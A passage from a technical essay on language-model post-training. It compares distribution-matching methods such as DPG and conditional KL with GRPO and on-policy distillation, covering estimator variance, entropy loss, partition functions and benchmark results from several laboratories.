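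DeepSeek's complaint about variance concerns a different calculation, the KL estimate in on-policy distillation. Many implementations estimate the KL at each position from the one token that the student sampled. DeepSeek found this estimate noisy and often unstable, so it computes the KL over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. But Huang and colleagues report that Kimi K3 uses the sampled-token version, so a noisy estimator is not enough to rule out a method at this scale.

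### Noise near the optimum

Huang and colleagues also prove that supervised training on a teacher's answers keeps moving a student at random even when the student already equals the teacher. The average update from m answers is zero, but individual updates have covariance F/m, where F is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the answer probabilities respond to the model's parameters. On-policy distillation leaves this student unchanged because it weights each answer by log(p/π), which is zero for every sample.

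The noise comes from how supervised training estimates the forward-KL gradient, not from forward KL itself. The baseline that Korbak and colleagues added to DPG removes this noise when the policy matches the target. The theorem is therefore an argument against rejection-sampling fine-tuning and DPG without a baseline, but not against DPG with one.

The ranking can reverse when the student is far from the teacher. If the teacher gives probability ε to answers that the student writes, the variance of on-policy distillation grows with the square of log(1/ε), while that of supervised training stays bounded. The experiments agree with both parts of the theory. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

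| Student | Teacher | Untrained student | Teacher's score | Supervised | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | same model after 50 GRPO steps | 8.1 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | same model after 200 GRPO steps | 8.1 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL | 53.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL | 15.3 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 |

The collapse to 3.2 is too large to dismiss, but each result comes from one seed, and on-policy distillation with nearby teachers led by a point or less. Those students also scored above their teachers. Exact imitation would have given them the same scores as their teachers, so the benchmark averages don't measure how well either method matched its target. A sensible compromise, which Huang and colleagues attribute to Qwen3, is to start with supervised training and finish with on-policy distillation.

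Their account of repeated training on a model's own answers is more relevant to lost variety. Suppose every answer earns the same reward and training uses no baseline. The average update is zero, but expected entropy still falls, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. For example, if two answers are equally likely, a random step to 60/40 or 40/60 lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673. Later steps start from the new proportions, so nothing pulls the policy back to 50/50. A target that contains the base model would pull it back, which is an argument for the kind of training that large recipes omit.

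### The partition function and next-token probabilities

Distribution matching needs a partition function for every prompt, but estimating it doesn't have to require extra samples. In the Lean experiments, making 128 base-model attempts on each of 10,000 problems would take 1.28 million attempts, compared with about 102,000 in the whole of training. Kruszewski and colleagues found that the attempts already used in training worked about as well. GFlowRL, one sign of interest in distribution matching at scale, also needs no extra samples.

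Huang and colleagues go further with conditional KL, a penalty that needs no partition function. For the correct answers in a group, it takes log(π(x)/a(x)) and subtracts the average over those answers. The subtraction removes both the partition function and the policy's overall gain in accuracy. What remains penalizes KL(π⁺‖p), the divergence between the policy's correct answers and the filtered target. Since wrong answers incur no penalty, the best policy for

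s − β·KL(π⁺‖p)

always passes and keeps the base model's proportions, whatever positive β the developer chooses. KL-penalized RL reaches this policy only in the limit as β goes to zero. Although Huang and colleagues present conditional KL as a way to regularize RL, this objective has the filtered target as its unique optimum.

In a test with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a conditional penalty with a weight of 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with a weight of 0.3, and accuracy was higher. On harder problems from another source, the model trained without a penalty lost much of its pass@k. The conditional penalty compares correct answers to the same prompt, so it has no effect when fewer than two are correct. Because training used only four answers per prompt, this happens most often on the hardest problems, where the penalty preserves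 variety least. Even so, the experiment shows that GRPO can be adapted to match a filtered target distribution with few additions.

The need for a reference model is a more lasting burden. DPG has to use the base model to compute a(x) for every sampled answer, while RL with β = 0 can discard it. Yet DeepSeek runs more than ten teachers. It stores their weights centrally, loads them on demand, and saves only each teacher's final hidden states, from which it later reconstructs the token probabilities. A laboratory willing to do this much work could keep one base model available if it expected a benefit.

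The larger obstacle may be what the reward-defined target leaves unspecified. A teacher gives the probability of every possible next token. For a filtered target, the probability of token t after a partial answer u is

p(t|u) = a(t|u)·Z(u,t)/Z(u),

where Z(u) is the chance that the base model will turn u into a passing answer. Computing this exactly would require that chance for each of 100,000 possible tokens. DPG avoids the calculation by scoring complete answers, and its variance is the price. Training a specialist with RL and then distilling it gives cheap next-token probabilities, although they belong to the specialist's distribution and not to the filtered target. No laboratory has given this as its reason for preferring distillation, but it would explain why DeepSeek matches teachers and not formulas.

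### Software, benchmarks and missing trials

A lack of software support explained the rarity of distribution matching better a few years ago than it does now. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that verl, a widely used RL library, can train a model to match a teacher using either reverse KL or forward KL, with forward KL computed over the teacher's most probable tokens. Liu and colleagues also built GFlowRL on verl. DPG mainly changes the weight on each sampled answer, so an engineer could add it to a GRPO program quickly.

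Years of tuning do not transfer easily to a new method. *What Broke & Why* reports that the same recipe gives different results in three popular libraries because they average the loss over tokens differently. A laboratory with a working GRPO setup knows its defaults and how it fails, and would have to learn the same things about DPG from scratch. This may be why laboratories stay with GRPO, but nobody has measured the effect.

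The evidence for a preference for pass@1 is indirect. Most chatbot users read one answer, and even GFlowRL's main mathematics results measure pass@1. DeepSeek's evaluations, however, don't rely only on pass@1. For programming contests, DeepSeek samples ten submissions per problem and scores a later success the same as that of human contestants who solved the problem after as many failed attempts. One of its pipelines for formal proofs generates several informal solutions, filters them and passes those that remain to a prover. Coverage is valuable in both settings, but the training stages that DeepSeek describes don't reward it directly.

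There is little evidence from training with learned rewards that could persuade a laboratory to switch to distribution matching. GFlowRL's large runs used mathematics with checkable answers, and MaD-RL matched the shares of categories in a 4-billion-parameter model. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has replaced conventional reward models with the policy itself, which judges answers against written criteria. RL trains the policy's judging and writing together, so the reward changes during training and can't define a fixed tilted target. Developers could fix the target by freezing a copy of the judge, but they would lose the joint improvement that DeepSeek considers an advantage.

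### Which reasons have documentation

Vero's developers dropped the KL penalty to let the policy move more freely, DeepSeek rejected sampled-token KL because of its variance, and Liu and colleagues removed a learned partition function that made training unstable. None of these documented decisions followed a published trial of DPG on a large model, and no such trial appears to exist. It is therefore conjecture that variance, habit or the demand for single answers kept DPG out of large-scale training. Variance is the most credible of these explanations given the calculation for long answers, at least for plain forward KL without clipping.

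If buyers valued many varied attempts, for instance in theorem proving or drug design, the preference for pass@1 would weaken first. Dropping the base model would also become harder to justify, because the savings would make the product worse. Developers would probably run the missing trials, since the results would have commercial value. Long answers would still make importance weights uneven, and developers might try rejection sampling, conditional KL or a better-chosen β before DPG.
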